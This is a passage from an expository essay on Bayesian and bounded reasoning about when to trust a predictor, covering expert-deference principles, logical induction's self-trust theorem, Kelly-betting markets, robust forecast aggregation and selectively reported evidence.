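In step 3, the link between the Master's call and the toss can come from uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, even if no single hypothesis contains it. Suppose that on one hypothesis the coin has two heads and the Master always says "heads", and on another it has two tails and the Master always says "tails". Within each hypothesis, the call carries no information about the toss, since both are fixed. But a reasoner who is unsure which hypothesis is true becomes certain of heads on hearing "heads". The joint distribution over calls and tosses still contains the link, which is enough for the argument.

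The inequality in step 2 also can't hold for a claim whose probability is already 0 or 1. An ideal Bayesian knows all of arithmetic, so it learns nothing from a Master who announces distant digits of pi, and it can trust the Master only about empirical claims.

### Twenty correct calls

Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin and the Master calls each toss in advance. A reasoner considers three hypotheses:

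- "Always right": every call is correct.
- "Late failure": the first 20 calls are correct and the next one is wrong.
- "Unrelated": the calls have nothing to do with the tosses, so each has a 1/2 chance of being correct.

Under all three hypotheses, the Master is equally likely to call heads or tails, so a call gives no evidence about which is true until the coin lands. "Always right" has a prior of 1/1024, or 2^(−10), as if it took a program of ten binary digits to state. "Late failure" has a prior of 2^(−20), because its program also has to specify when the failure comes. "Unrelated" has the remaining probability.

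| Correct calls so far | Always right | Late failure | Unrelated | Chance that the next call is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 0.05% | 49.95% | 75.02% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.85% |

Each correct call halves the probability of "unrelated" relative to "always right". The first ten calls offset the low prior of "always right", and ten more make it about a thousand times as probable as "unrelated". The remaining 0.15% chance of an error on the next call comes mostly from "late failure", under which an error is certain. The rest comes from "unrelated", under which the Master is wrong half the time.

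This reasoner's initial scepticism also adds only a small penalty. If the Master is always right, a reasoner who gives "always right" a prior of 2^(−10) incurs a total penalty of at most 10 bits, by the same bound that holds for Solomonoff's reasoner. Someone who went on treating the calls as unrelated to the tosses would incur one bit per toss, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 tosses.

The odds of "always right" against "late failure" start at 1024 to 1 and are the same after 20 correct calls, because both hypotheses assign probability 1 to each of those calls. The reasoner's preference for "always right" therefore comes entirely from its prior.

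A correct 21st call would refute "late failure", but an ideal Bayesian also has hypotheses on which the Master first fails at call 22, at call 23, and so on. Suppose all the hypotheses of eventual failure together start with the same weight as "always right", and "correct for n calls, then wrong" gets a share of 1/(n(n+1)) of that weight. These shares sum to 1. After N correct calls, the hypotheses not yet refuted hold 1/N of the group's original weight. If we ignore "unrelated", the odds that the Master will never fail are then N to 1, and the chance of an error on the next call is 1/(N+1)². That is about 0.2% after 20 calls and one in a million after 1,000.

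So the reasoner grows more confident, even though no call is ever evidence for "always right" over a failure still to come. This happens because the weights have a finite total, which leaves little for failures in the distant future. Someone who started with most of their weight on a failure at the millionth call would be just as coherent, and 999,999 correct calls wouldn't change their mind.

### A link without a mechanism

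The hypothesis "always right" doesn't explain how the Master predicts correctly. Demski grants that the reasoner can form such a hypothesis just by taking its other beliefs and ruling out every case in which the Master and the world disagree. In the coin example, "unrelated" gives 1/4 to each of the four combinations of call and toss. Removing the two mismatches and scaling up the rest gives 1/2 to each match, as "always right" does. Such a hypothesis may start with a low prior and still end up with the most weight, because its rivals keep losing weight for failing to use the Master's forecasts.

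Solomonoff's reasoner could come to trust the Master however complicated the Master's real method is, because a program that predicts the tosses by copying the calls is short. The reasoner could even come to trust a Master who used a halting oracle, although none of its own hypotheses could reproduce the oracle's answers.

The sentence "the Master is always right" does not specify even a bare link between forecast and event. Suppose a reasoner gives an earthquake tomorrow a 1% chance, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the Master will forecast one, whatever is going to happen. Ruling out the cases where the forecast is wrong leaves 0.9% for a correctly forecast earthquake and 9.9% for a correctly forecast quiet day. Rescaling these to total 100% raises the chance of an earthquake to 8.3%. But if the Master foresees the day and reports it, the chance of an earthquake stays at 1%, and the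 chance that the Master forecasts one drops from 90% to 1%. The Master is infallible on both hypotheses, but they give different probabilities for an earthquake. A Bayesian has to choose between them, or give weight to both, before it can use either.

"Inside view" can therefore mean two things. In a *thin* sense, a reasoner has an inside view of the Master if it has a complete hypothesis whose joint distribution includes the link between the forecasts and the events. In a *thick* sense, it needs an account of the mechanism that makes the forecasts come true. Demski's argument shows that an ideal Bayesian who trusts the Master has an inside view in the thin sense, but not that it knows the mechanism.

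An ideal Bayesian has every computable mechanism among its hypotheses, but it may still not know which one is right. Suppose half the prior for "always right" belongs to the bare link, and half to the hypothesis that the person tossing the coin is an accomplice who can make it land as the Master has called it. After 20 correct calls, each hypothesis has a probability of about 49.9%. The reasoner is almost certain that the next call will be correct, but it has learned nothing about which of the two hypotheses explains the Master's success.

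Other evidence could settle that question. If a stranger takes over the tossing and the calls start to fail, the accomplice hypothesis becomes more probable. Until such evidence appears, Demski considers trust in a bare link reasonable given the evidence, though not a form of understanding.

### Taking over someone else's probabilities

The Master names one outcome, but most forecasters give probabilities. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, describes someone who opens a weather app and is completely surprised to see a 30% chance that a hurricane will strike London on Thursday. In the orthodox Bayesian account, this report is evidence like any other. Suppose the person's prior for the hurricane is 1 in 1,000, and they think the app is 400 times more likely to show "30%" when a hurricane is coming than when one isn't. Their posterior is then about 29%. If they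 think it is only 40 times more likely, their posterior is about 4%.

This calculation does not use the number 30% itself. If the app had shown a picture of a cat instead, with the same likelihoods, the posterior would have been the same. Roussos regards this as a defect when the source is good, because one's own probability ought then to be close to the reported number.

Philosophers often deal with this by adding a rule to the laws of probability. Write P for the reasoner's probabilities and Q for the source's. In a definition that Roussos takes from Haim Gaifman, the source is an *expert* for the reasoner if merely knowing its probability for a claim makes the reasoner adopt it:

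P(H | Q(H) = x) = x

The rule defines what it means to defer to a source completely. This matters well beyond weather apps because, according to *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016, first published in 1986), the experimental sciences now mainly provide knowledge of probabilities.

A good record can justify treating a source this way. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Someone who knows that a forecaster is calibrated, and has nothing else to go on, should adopt the forecaster's numbers. This rule describes complete deference but doesn't explain how a source earns it. If we read the Master's "heads" as a probability of 100%, an expert's call would make the reasoner certain of heads. After 20 correct calls, the ideal Bayesian in the example gives heads a probability of 99.85%, which rises with every further success but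 never reaches 100%.

Bas van Fraassen had applied the same formula to a person's own future opinions in 1984, under the name *Reflection*:

P now(H | P later(H) = x) = x

Reflection concerns how people's expected future opinions should constrain their current ones. Someone who is sure they will later be 25% confident of rain tomorrow should be 25% confident now. This follows from the laws of probability for an ideal Bayesian that knows it will change its beliefs only by conditioning on what it learns. After ten correct calls, the reasoner in the example gives "always right" a probability of 50%. The next call has a 75% chance of being correct, which would raise this to 67%, and a 25% chance of being wrong, which would lower it to 0. The reasoner's average probability after that call is therefore still 50%.

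People are less reliable than an ideal Bayesian. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses two well-known counterexamples to the reflection principle. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive well, but he shouldn't be confident of it now, because he distrusts his later judgement. Joe is sure that he had sushi for breakfast, although he expects to have forgotten it in a year, when he will merely have lost information. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics who raised cases of this kind, many of them modelled on Ulysses foreseeing what the sirens would do to him. He defended a more general principle without relying on Dutch book arguments.

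Elga's repair for cases like Joe's also applies to other people. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance but doesn't know that the reasoner has been secretly seeding the clouds. The reasoner shouldn't adopt the 5%, or ignore it either, but should ask what the forecaster would think if told about the seeding. Elga calls a source that one treats in this way a *guru*. If X is the reasoner's extra information, then

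P(H | the source's probabilities are Q) = Q(H | X)

If Joe's future self had Joe's present memory of breakfast, he would be confident about the sushi, so Joe can defer to him as a guru. The formula doesn't help Bob, because his judgement will be impaired whatever he knows.

Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer completely to anyone. If a trusted forecaster is confident that it will snow, he will believe her, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she has gone mad. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people can't be certain that they can recognise one. An ideal Bayesian allows for an adviser who has gone mad or was misjudged by leaving some weight on hypotheses like "late failure" and "unrelated".

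### Experts who doubt themselves

An expert may also be unsure whether they are the expert. Dorst, in *Evidence*, calls such experts *modest* and shows that Gaifman's rule fails for them. Suppose the reasoner knows that either Imani or the reasoner is the expert on some question. Imani is certain that she is, while the reasoner thinks it is 50-50, and each knows the other's opinion. The reasoner then learns that the expert, whoever it is, is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. By Gaifman's rule, the reasoner should be 50% confident too. But Imani is 100% confident, so the expert must be the reasoner, who should therefore be 0% confident that Imani is the expert.

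The rule fails because the reasoner has learned something the expert didn't know, and because an exact figure can count against a claim. If an expert's confidence tends to be higher when a claim is true, then learning that it is only 50% may be bad news for the claim. Learning that it is at least 50% can't be. Dorst therefore weakens the rule so that it uses only lower limits:

P(H | Q(H) ≥ t) ≥ t

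In words, if the reasoner learns that the expert is at least 70% confident of something, the reasoner should be at least 70% confident of it too. In the example, only Imani is that confident that she is the expert, so the reasoner should become certain that she is. Dorst calls this rule Simple Trust. The full principle, *Trust*, requires the same after any further information G comes in:

P(H | G and Q(H | G) ≥ t) ≥ t

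Dorst is mainly concerned with an unusual expert, the opinions that a person's own evidence supports. People can be unsure what their evidence supports even in simple cases, such as judging which of two spoons is longer. If they were always sure, they would have no reason to reconsider when an equally competent colleague looked at the same spoons and disagreed.

Trust allows a great deal of this self-doubt, but it limits how far a person's opinions about the world can differ from their opinions about what their evidence supports. Someone who is 90% sure that their evidence supports at least 90% confidence in a claim must be at least 81% confident of it. By Simple Trust, they give the claim at least a 90% chance if their evidence supports it that strongly, and they are 90% sure that it does, so their confidence must be at least 0.9 × 0.9.

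Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues propose in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that a reasoner defers to an expert if it would rather base its decisions on the expert's probabilities than on its own. Suppose a coin lies under a cup and the reasoner thinks heads and tails equally likely. The expert gives heads 90% if the coin shows heads, and tails 80% if it shows tails. The reasoner should bet using the expert's probabilities, because they are closer to the truth than its own either way. Yet Gaifman's rule fails again, because a reasoner that learns the expert gives heads exactly 90% can work out that the coin shows heads, and should then be certain of heads rather than 90% confident.

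Another popular repair, *New Reflection*, has the reasoner adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that those opinions are the expert's. This is too weak. Suppose instead that the expert gives only 20% to whichever side of the coin is up. If the expert learned its own opinions, it would work out which side is up. The reasoner would do the same on learning the expert's opinions, so New Reflection is satisfied. But the expert hasn't learned its own opinions, and would lose every even-money bet it made on the coin.

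Trust rules out this anti-expert. Dorst had conjectured that a reasoner who trusts an expert would always rather let the expert decide, but Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample with three possible cases. In the table, the expert's probabilities depend on which case is actual. The last column gives the expected profit on a bet that pays 29 in case 1, loses 3 in case 2 and loses 13 in case 3.

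| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Expert, if case 1 is actual | 45% | 10% | 45% | +6.90 |
| Expert, if case 2 is actual | 15% | 70% | 15% | +0.30 |
| Expert, if case 3 is actual | 30% | 10% | 60% | +0.60 |

The expert would take the bet in every case, but the reasoner expects to lose on it, even though the reasoner's probabilities satisfy Trust. Dorst and colleagues rule out such cases by extending the principle from claims to quantities, such as the profit on a bet. If the reasoner learns that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, its own estimate should be at least t. They prove that this principle, *Total Trust*, holds exactly when the reasoner would let the expert make any decision for it. This is also equivalent to the reasoner expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its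 own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

Most experts deserve deference only within their field. A person may defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether old fruit is safe to eat. Dorst and colleagues show that when deference is limited to one question, Gaifman's rule can be too strong even for an expert with no self-doubt. Suppose a forecaster always gives rain a probability of 80% or 20%, and the reasoner thinks it rains 90% of the time after an "80%" forecast and 10% of the time after a "20%" forecast. The forecaster is too cautious, so the reasoner should be 90% confident of rain on hearing "80%". But the reasoner would still do better to let the forecaster place its bets on rain than to bet without hearing the forecast.

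All these principles constrain the probability of a claim given what the source thinks, regardless of how the source arrives at its opinions. They fit the thin sense of inside view. A reasoner whose joint distribution links the forecaster to the weather can satisfy Total Trust about rain without knowing any meteorology.

A joint distribution of this kind is hard for anyone but an ideal Bayesian to supply. According to Roussos, the orthodox account requires a prior for every report that any expert might make on any subject, and for how those reports depend on one another. Gaifman's rule supplies some of these numbers but still requires the reasoner to have a probability already for everything an expert might bring up. Because London doesn't get hurricanes, the person who opened the app may never have thought about one hitting the city, let alone about an app giving it exactly 30%. Roussos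 proposes letting the report set the new probability directly, so that people could defer even on questions they had never considered.

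## How a bounded reasoner can trust a predictor on its record alone

A bounded reasoner who meets the Great Master has no joint distribution linking the Master's forecasts to the world, but it can still learn to rely on them. In logical induction, a trader that bets on whatever the Master announces is enough for this.

Suppose the deductive process publishes each of the Master's calls and later publishes how the coin landed. The market then prices two sentences about each toss, "the Master calls heads" and "the coin lands heads". The *copying trader* buys whichever sentence is cheaper and sells the other. Once the Master has called heads, a share in the first sentence costs about $1, but a share in the second may still cost 50 cents. The trader sells the first, buys the second, and makes 50 cents if the coin lands heads. It needs as little understanding as the trader that did the same with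 a sentence and its double negation. Its program contains nothing about coins or how the Master works.

If the Master never errs, a logical inductor's prices for the two sentences must converge. Otherwise the copying trader could gain without limit by making a small bet, waiting for the coin to land, collecting its winnings and betting again. So the market comes to price heads near $1 when the Master calls heads, even though no trader has an explanation for why the Master is right.

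The same trade works in arithmetic, where an ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from the Master. A logical inductor that gives 50% to the claim that a remote digit of pi is odd can learn to raise that probability to nearly 100% when the Master announces the claim, long before the deductive process reaches that digit.

### Weighting experts by their record

Logical induction guarantees only that the prices eventually draw together. A simpler theory, *prediction with expert advice*, also limits the extra error made while learning. In it, N experts each give a probability for the next event, and a forecaster combines these probabilities.

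1. Give every expert the same weight, 1/N.
2. Forecast the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to it, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

Under the logarithmic penalty used for Solomonoff's reasoner, the forecaster's total penalty never exceeds that of the best of N experts by more than log₂ N bits, however many events there are. This bound is about 10 bits for a thousand experts and 20 for a million. The proof is the same as before, with 1/N as each expert's starting weight.

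Step 3 is Bayes's rule with experts in place of hypotheses, but an expert has to supply much less than a hypothesis does. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses determines a probability for every possible sequence. An expert gives one number at a time, for the event that actually comes next, and may get that number from anywhere, including the Master. The bound holds for any forecasts and any outcomes, even if an opponent picks both.

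### The coin calls as a market

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that a betting market applies this weighting rule without anyone administering it, provided that every trader follows the *Kelly rule*. The rule is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If a trader gives an event probability p, and a share that pays $1 if the event happens costs m dollars, with p higher than m, that fraction is (p − m)/(1 − m). Staking everything on each favourable bet maximises expected profit but almost certainly leads to bankruptcy eventually. Always staking the same small sum avoids this but doesn't build on earlier winnings.

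For example, if a trader with $100 thinks an event is 75% likely and shares cost 50 cents, the trader stakes half of the money and buys 100 shares. The trader ends up with $150 if the event happens and $50 if it doesn't. In general, the rule multiplies a trader's wealth by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, even when the trader bets against the event.

Since the traders bet only with one another, their total wealth stays the same. The price must therefore be the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. A trader's share of the wealth then changes exactly as a hypothesis's probability does under Bayes's rule.

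We can now rerun the Master's coin calls as a market where two traders, with $1,024 between them, bet on whether each call will be correct. The copying trader has $1, which matches the prior of 1/1024 that the ideal Bayesian gave to "always right", and is certain that each call will be correct. The coin trader has the other $1,023 and always puts the chance at 50%.

| Correct calls so far | Copying trader's wealth | Coin trader's wealth | Price of "the next call is correct" |
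|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1,023.00 | 50.05 cents |
| 10 | $512.25 | $511.75 | 75.01 cents |
| 20 | $1,023.00 | $1.00 | 99.95 cents |

Each correct call doubles the copying trader's wealth relative to the coin trader's, just as it doubled the odds of "always right" against "unrelated". After 20 calls, each trader has the wealth the other started with. The market's probability is then 99.95%, slightly above the ideal Bayesian's 99.85%, because the Bayesian also allows for "late failure", which no trader in this market is betting on.

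The two reasoners do the same arithmetic with different inputs. Before the Master speaks, the Bayesian needs a probability for each thing the Master might say. In the earthquake example, it must also decide whether the Master's infallibility makes an earthquake more likely. The copying trader has no opinion about earthquakes until the Master announces one. The Bayesian also weighs every computable rival to "always right", while the market contains only the rivals someone thought to include.

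The price in such a market can adjust to evidence even if no trader changes their beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 1/2. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely because money moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones.

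### What one failure costs

If the 21st call is wrong, the market's penalty is about 11 bits, because it had priced a failure at about 0.05 cents, or one chance in 2,052.

| | First 20 calls, all correct | Failed 21st call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin trader | 20 bits | 1 bit | 21 bits |
| Market | 10.0 bits | 11.0 bits | 21.0 bits |

The market had been 10 bits ahead of the coin trader, and the failure brings them level to within about a thousandth of a bit. The same would happen if the failure came after 1,000 correct calls. It would add about 991 bits to the market's penalty, but the market would already have saved nearly as many by trusting the Master. Over the whole series, a reasoner who learns to trust the Master in this way does almost as well as one who ignored the Master throughout, and does far better if the Master never fails. This is a good reason to rely on a record without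 an explanation, at least when the total penalty is what matters.

The copying trader itself does much worse, because the failure leaves it with nothing. It was certain, so the Kelly rule had it stake all its money on every call. Even if the Master is right about the next million tosses, the copying trader can't bet on any of them, and the market price of each call stays at 50 cents.

One remedy is to stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, as many gamblers do. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to following the full rule with a belief between one's own and the market price. A copying trader that staked nine-tenths of the Kelly amount would keep a tenth of its wealth after the failure and could rebuild. The market would still lose about 10 bits on the failed call, because its price would have been almost as extreme. In another simulation, where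 all 100 traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price never settled and gave recent outcomes more weight than old ones. That is a drawback when the true frequency is constant, as it was there, but it could help with a predictor whose quality changes.

The market benefits more if the copying trader allows for some doubt. Suppose the copying trader gives each call a 99% chance of being correct and follows the full Kelly rule. The failed call then adds only 6.6 bits to the market's loss, for a total of 16.9, compared with the coin trader's 21. The copying trader still has 94% of the money afterwards, and the market gives the next call a 96% chance of being correct.

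### When one decision matters more than the rest

A bound on the total penalty treats every call alike, whatever the stakes. Suppose the first 20 calls were about coin tosses and the 21st is about whether a mushroom is safe to eat. At a price of 99.95 cents, someone who maximises expected value will take a gamble whose possible loss is 2,000 times its possible gain. If the Master is wrong, the reasoner is poisoned, but its total penalty may still be 21 bits, no worse than the coin trader's.

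We could try to repair this by counting the mushroom as heavily as a million coin tosses. The market then loses about 11 million bits on the failed call and the coin trader loses only one million, so the market no longer ends up even with the trader. If the market had made a million separate small calls, it would have lost 11 bits on the first failure and adjusted its price before the next, but with one large call it takes the whole loss before it has any failure to learn from.

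The bound holds even when an opponent picks the outcomes, but it gives little protection here because the opponent may also pick when the predictor fails. A swindler could call 20 tosses correctly just to be believed about the mushroom. A third trader, also given $1, can guard against this by copying the Master on small matters and betting against the Master on large ones. During the 20 tosses, the two copying traders make identical bets and grow equally rich. They then make opposite bets about the mushroom, and the price is 50 cents.

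A record of small successes doesn't distinguish these two traders, so the price depends on how much money each started with. An ideal Bayesian's probability would likewise depend on its priors for an honest Master and a swindler. But the Bayesian would have considered the swindler from the start, whereas a bounded reasoner has to think of adding the third trader before it eats the mushroom.

### Trusting one's own later beliefs

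A bounded reasoner's later self is also a predictor whose methods it can't follow in detail. A logical inductor's prices on day 2ⁿ may depend on far more computation than it can do by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor nevertheless learns to defer to those later prices.

Their *self-trust* theorem concerns a series of claims that a program can write down quickly, one for each day n, and a later day such as 2ⁿ. Choose a threshold p, which may vary from day to day. Let T be 1 if the nth claim is true and 0 if it is false. Let S be 1 if the claim's price on the later day is clearly above p and 0 if it is p or less, with values in between for prices in a narrow band just above p. Then

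E now(T × S) ≳ p × E now(S)

where "E now" is the expected value according to the prices on day n, and "≳" means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by E now(S) gives a rough reading:

P now(claim | P later(claim) > p) ≳ p

If the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 95% confident of a claim, it should now give the claim at least about 95% on that supposition, even if it currently gives the claim only 10%. This has the same form as Dorst's Simple Trust, with the later self as the expert. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the reflection principle, in which the reasoner's current probability for a claim comes to match its current expectation of its later probability.

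An example shows why the inequality has to hold. Suppose the market gives a 20% chance that the price of some claim will later be above 90 cents. It also sells a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and its later price is above 90 cents. By the inequality, that ticket should cost at least 0.9 × 20 = 18 cents.

1. A trader buys the ticket for 10 cents. It also sells, for 18 cents, a promise to pay 90 cents if the later price is above 90 cents. It is now 8 cents ahead.
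2. If the later price is 90 cents or less, the ticket and the promise are both worth nothing.
3. If the later price is higher, the trader owes 90 cents. But its ticket now pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, just like an ordinary share, so the trader can sell it for more than 90 cents.

The trader keeps at least 8 cents either way. If the market kept making such mistakes, the trader could repeat this profit without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

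This trader makes money as long as the market buys at its own later price, whether or not that price is accurate or the claim is true, whereas the copying trader makes money only if the Master is right. Self-trust is therefore closer to a requirement of consistency over time than to a judgment based on a record. Other theorems about logical inductors give reasons to think that the later prices are also more accurate.

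The switch S changes gradually over a narrow band because a sharp cut-off would make the theorem false for some claims about the reasoner's later beliefs. One such claim is "on the later day, the price of this claim will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, the claim is false, so a reasoner that supposes this should give the claim a probability near 0, and a logical inductor does. If it supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives the claim a probability of roughly 50%.

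Like the other guarantees of logical induction, the theorem holds only asymptotically. A logical inductor could ignore its later beliefs for the first billion days and still satisfy the theorem. The bound for expert advice holds from the first forecast onwards, but the forecaster in that theory learns each outcome before making the next forecast, while a logical inductor can have many unresolved claims at once and wait years for the proofs.

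### Several predictors and no model of what they know

Reasoners often have to combine several predictors without knowing how their information overlaps. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies how to form reasonably accurate beliefs when limits on information, computation or communication rule out a perfect answer. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have the disease as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%.

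Now suppose five such tests all come back positive. If their errors are independent, the probability is about 99%. If they always agree, the last four add no information and the probability is still 1%. An ideal Bayesian's joint distribution would include how the tests are related, but a patient may have no data about this.

The same problem affects the choice of a formula for combining forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 99% and another gives it 50%. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities and gives 74.5%. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds and gives about 91%. Linear pooling tends to suit forecasters who share most of their information, and logarithmic pooling those with independent sources, according to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025). Someone who doesn't know whether their forecasters share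 information can't choose a formula on this basis.

*Robust aggregation* is the search for a way to combine experts' forecasts with a guarantee that holds across many possible overlaps in their information. The results have been discouraging. Frongillo and colleagues report that, even under natural assumptions, no method of combining the forecasts is more than a constant factor better in the worst case than following an expert picked at random.

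A small version of their main example shows the difficulty. Three experts estimate the sum of four independent numbers, each zero on average. Each expert sees one number that the others don't, plus a fourth that all three see, and reports the sum of the two.

| | Private numbers | Shared number | Reports | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 2, −1, 3 | 1 | 3, 0, 4 | 5 |
| Case 2 | 3, 0, 4 | 0 | 3, 0, 4 | 7 |

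The reports are identical in the two cases, so no formula applied to them can give the right total in both. We can solve this by also asking the first expert to predict the second expert's report. The first expert knows the shared number and expects the second's private number to be zero, so this prediction equals the shared number. The sum of the three reports is 7 and includes the shared number three times, so subtracting it twice gives the right total, which is 5 in case 1 and 7 in case 2.

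Frongillo and colleagues generalise this to totals of independent numbers in which any group of experts may share a number. They measure error on a scale from 0, for someone who has all the experts' information, to 1, for someone who ignores the experts and guesses the average expected beforehand. With n experts and d questions, the lowest achievable worst-case error is 1 − d/n. For ten experts, that is 0.9 with one question, 0.5 with five and 0 with ten. The questioner can encourage honest answers by paying each expert for how closely they predict the other expert's report.

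In this scheme, the experts need a model of how their information overlaps, but the questioner does not. The theory assumes that the experts all know the joint distribution of the numbers, and some questions require them to reason about what many other experts believe. This arrangement is useful if the experts understand their field better than the questioner does. It is less useful for a reasoner with a single predictor like the Master, because there is no second expert to ask about.

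Two later papers vary how much the person combining the forecasts knows. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) considers someone who combines two experts' forecasts but knows only a range of possible relationships between the experts' information and the outcome. It compares this person's forecasts with those of someone who knows the actual relationship. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) points out that a forecast from a robust formula may not be one that any Bayesian would hold, whatever the evidence. It investigates when the experts' forecasts alone are enough to construct a better-informed expert whose forecasts would be Bayesian beliefs.

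A long record doesn't always solve the problem either, because the bound for expert advice compares the forecaster only with the best single expert. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two fair coins, and the forecaster has to predict whether they match. One expert sees the first coin and another sees the second. Each expert correctly says 50% every time, and so does any weighted average of the two. The forecaster does exactly as well as the best expert but loses one bit on every toss, even though what the two experts see together determines the answer.

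## Can a bounded Bayesian believe that a speaker is always honest?

The copying trader lets a market rely on the Great Master, but a trader is not a Bayesian hypothesis. To remain Bayesian, a bounded reasoner has to give some probability to "this source is always right" and then condition on what the source says. This was easy with the coin calls, because the Master had to call every toss. Most sources choose what to talk about, so they can mislead people without saying anything false.

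### Being told something and its being true

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is and never opens the contestant's door or the door with the car. He opens door 3 to show a goat. The contestant should condition on "Hall opened door 3", because conditioning only on "the car is not behind door 3" ignores how Hall chose the door, and leaves doors 1 and 2 at 1/2 each. Let q be the probability that Hall opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1 and he could open either door 2 or door 3.

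| Car behind | Prior | Chance that Hall opens door 3 | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | q | q/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of door 1 is now q/(1 + q). That is 1/3 if Hall chooses at random, 1/2 if he opens door 3 whenever he can, and 0 if he opens it only when he must.

Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* explains when conditioning on X gives the same answer as conditioning on being told X. The source must be equally likely to report X in every case where X is true. For door 3, this requires q = 1. But a host with q = 1 opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the shortcut fails for door 2. No value of q makes the shortcut right for both doors.

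A coin example in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows how large the effect can be. A coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and a listener has no idea which side. A speaker tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that tosses 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. If the speaker picked those three tosses before seeing them land, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the listener should be 89% sure that it does. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails, so the odds that the coin favours heads are 1 to 16 and the listener should be only 6% sure.

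The standard rule for selected evidence is to condition on "the speaker said X", not just on X. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* discusses a "clever arguer", hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, who must tell the truth but can leave facts out. A buyer who knows how the arguer picks facts can correct for the selection.

Knowing how a source selects its reports can be difficult. Grünwald and Halpern discuss van Fraassen's puzzle about Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier who radios her headquarters. Headquarters replies that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half of it. Like the person who opened the weather app in Roussos's example, Judy almost certainly had no prior for such a message. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for people who don't know how their source selects its reports. The contestant in the Monty Hall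 problem can manage without knowing this, because the probability of door 1, the contestant's first choice, is never above 1/2, so switching never lowers the chance of winning.

### A prover who picks the theorems

Selection also matters in mathematics. Suppose that a reasoner has computable probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic. They obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and they give every theorem a probability above 0. A prover shows the reasoner one theorem after another, and the reasoner conditions on each. According to *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, the prover can push the probability of any sentence A that isn't already at 0 or 1 as low or as high as it likes, without showing anything false. The simplest proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant:

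1. Some theorem B has a probability of at most 1/2 on the supposition that A is true. Otherwise the reasoner's probabilities given A would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.
2. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is a theorem too. The prover shows the reasoner this second theorem.
3. The reasoner deletes the cases in which A is true and B is false. They hold at least half of A's probability, while the cases in which A is false all survive. The odds of A therefore fall by at least half.

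If A starts at 50%, four such theorems lower its probability to at most 33%, 20%, 11% and 6% in turn. The prover can then raise it again by doing the same to "not A", and can keep alternating forever.

Something like step 3 happens to mathematicians. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, to show that a ball can be split into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this may well make someone doubt the axiom. The prover, though, is looking for consequences that the reasoner finds implausible even though they are theorems. Even without an enemy, a reasoner could mislead itself by looking for proofs in an unlucky order, much as nostalgebraist's chains of claims raised a probability without any evidence.

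Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If a person shows you balls they picked from a ball pit, you should take into account how they picked them before you conclude anything about the colours in the pit.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of doing this for theorems. Every sentence S gets a positive weight μ(S), and the weights add up to 1. The reasoner expects to hear an endless series of sentences that nature draws at random according to these weights. Nature redraws any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of S is the probability that S appears somewhere in the series. When the reasoner sees its first theorem, it conditions on that theorem being the first sentence in the series. It then conditions on the second theorem being the second sentence,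 and so on.

As long as the sentences so far don't settle S, the next one will be S with probability at least μ(S). The probability of S therefore can't fall below μ(S), and for the same reason it can't rise above 1 − μ(not S), whatever the prover does. The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the prover eventually shows, not on their order.

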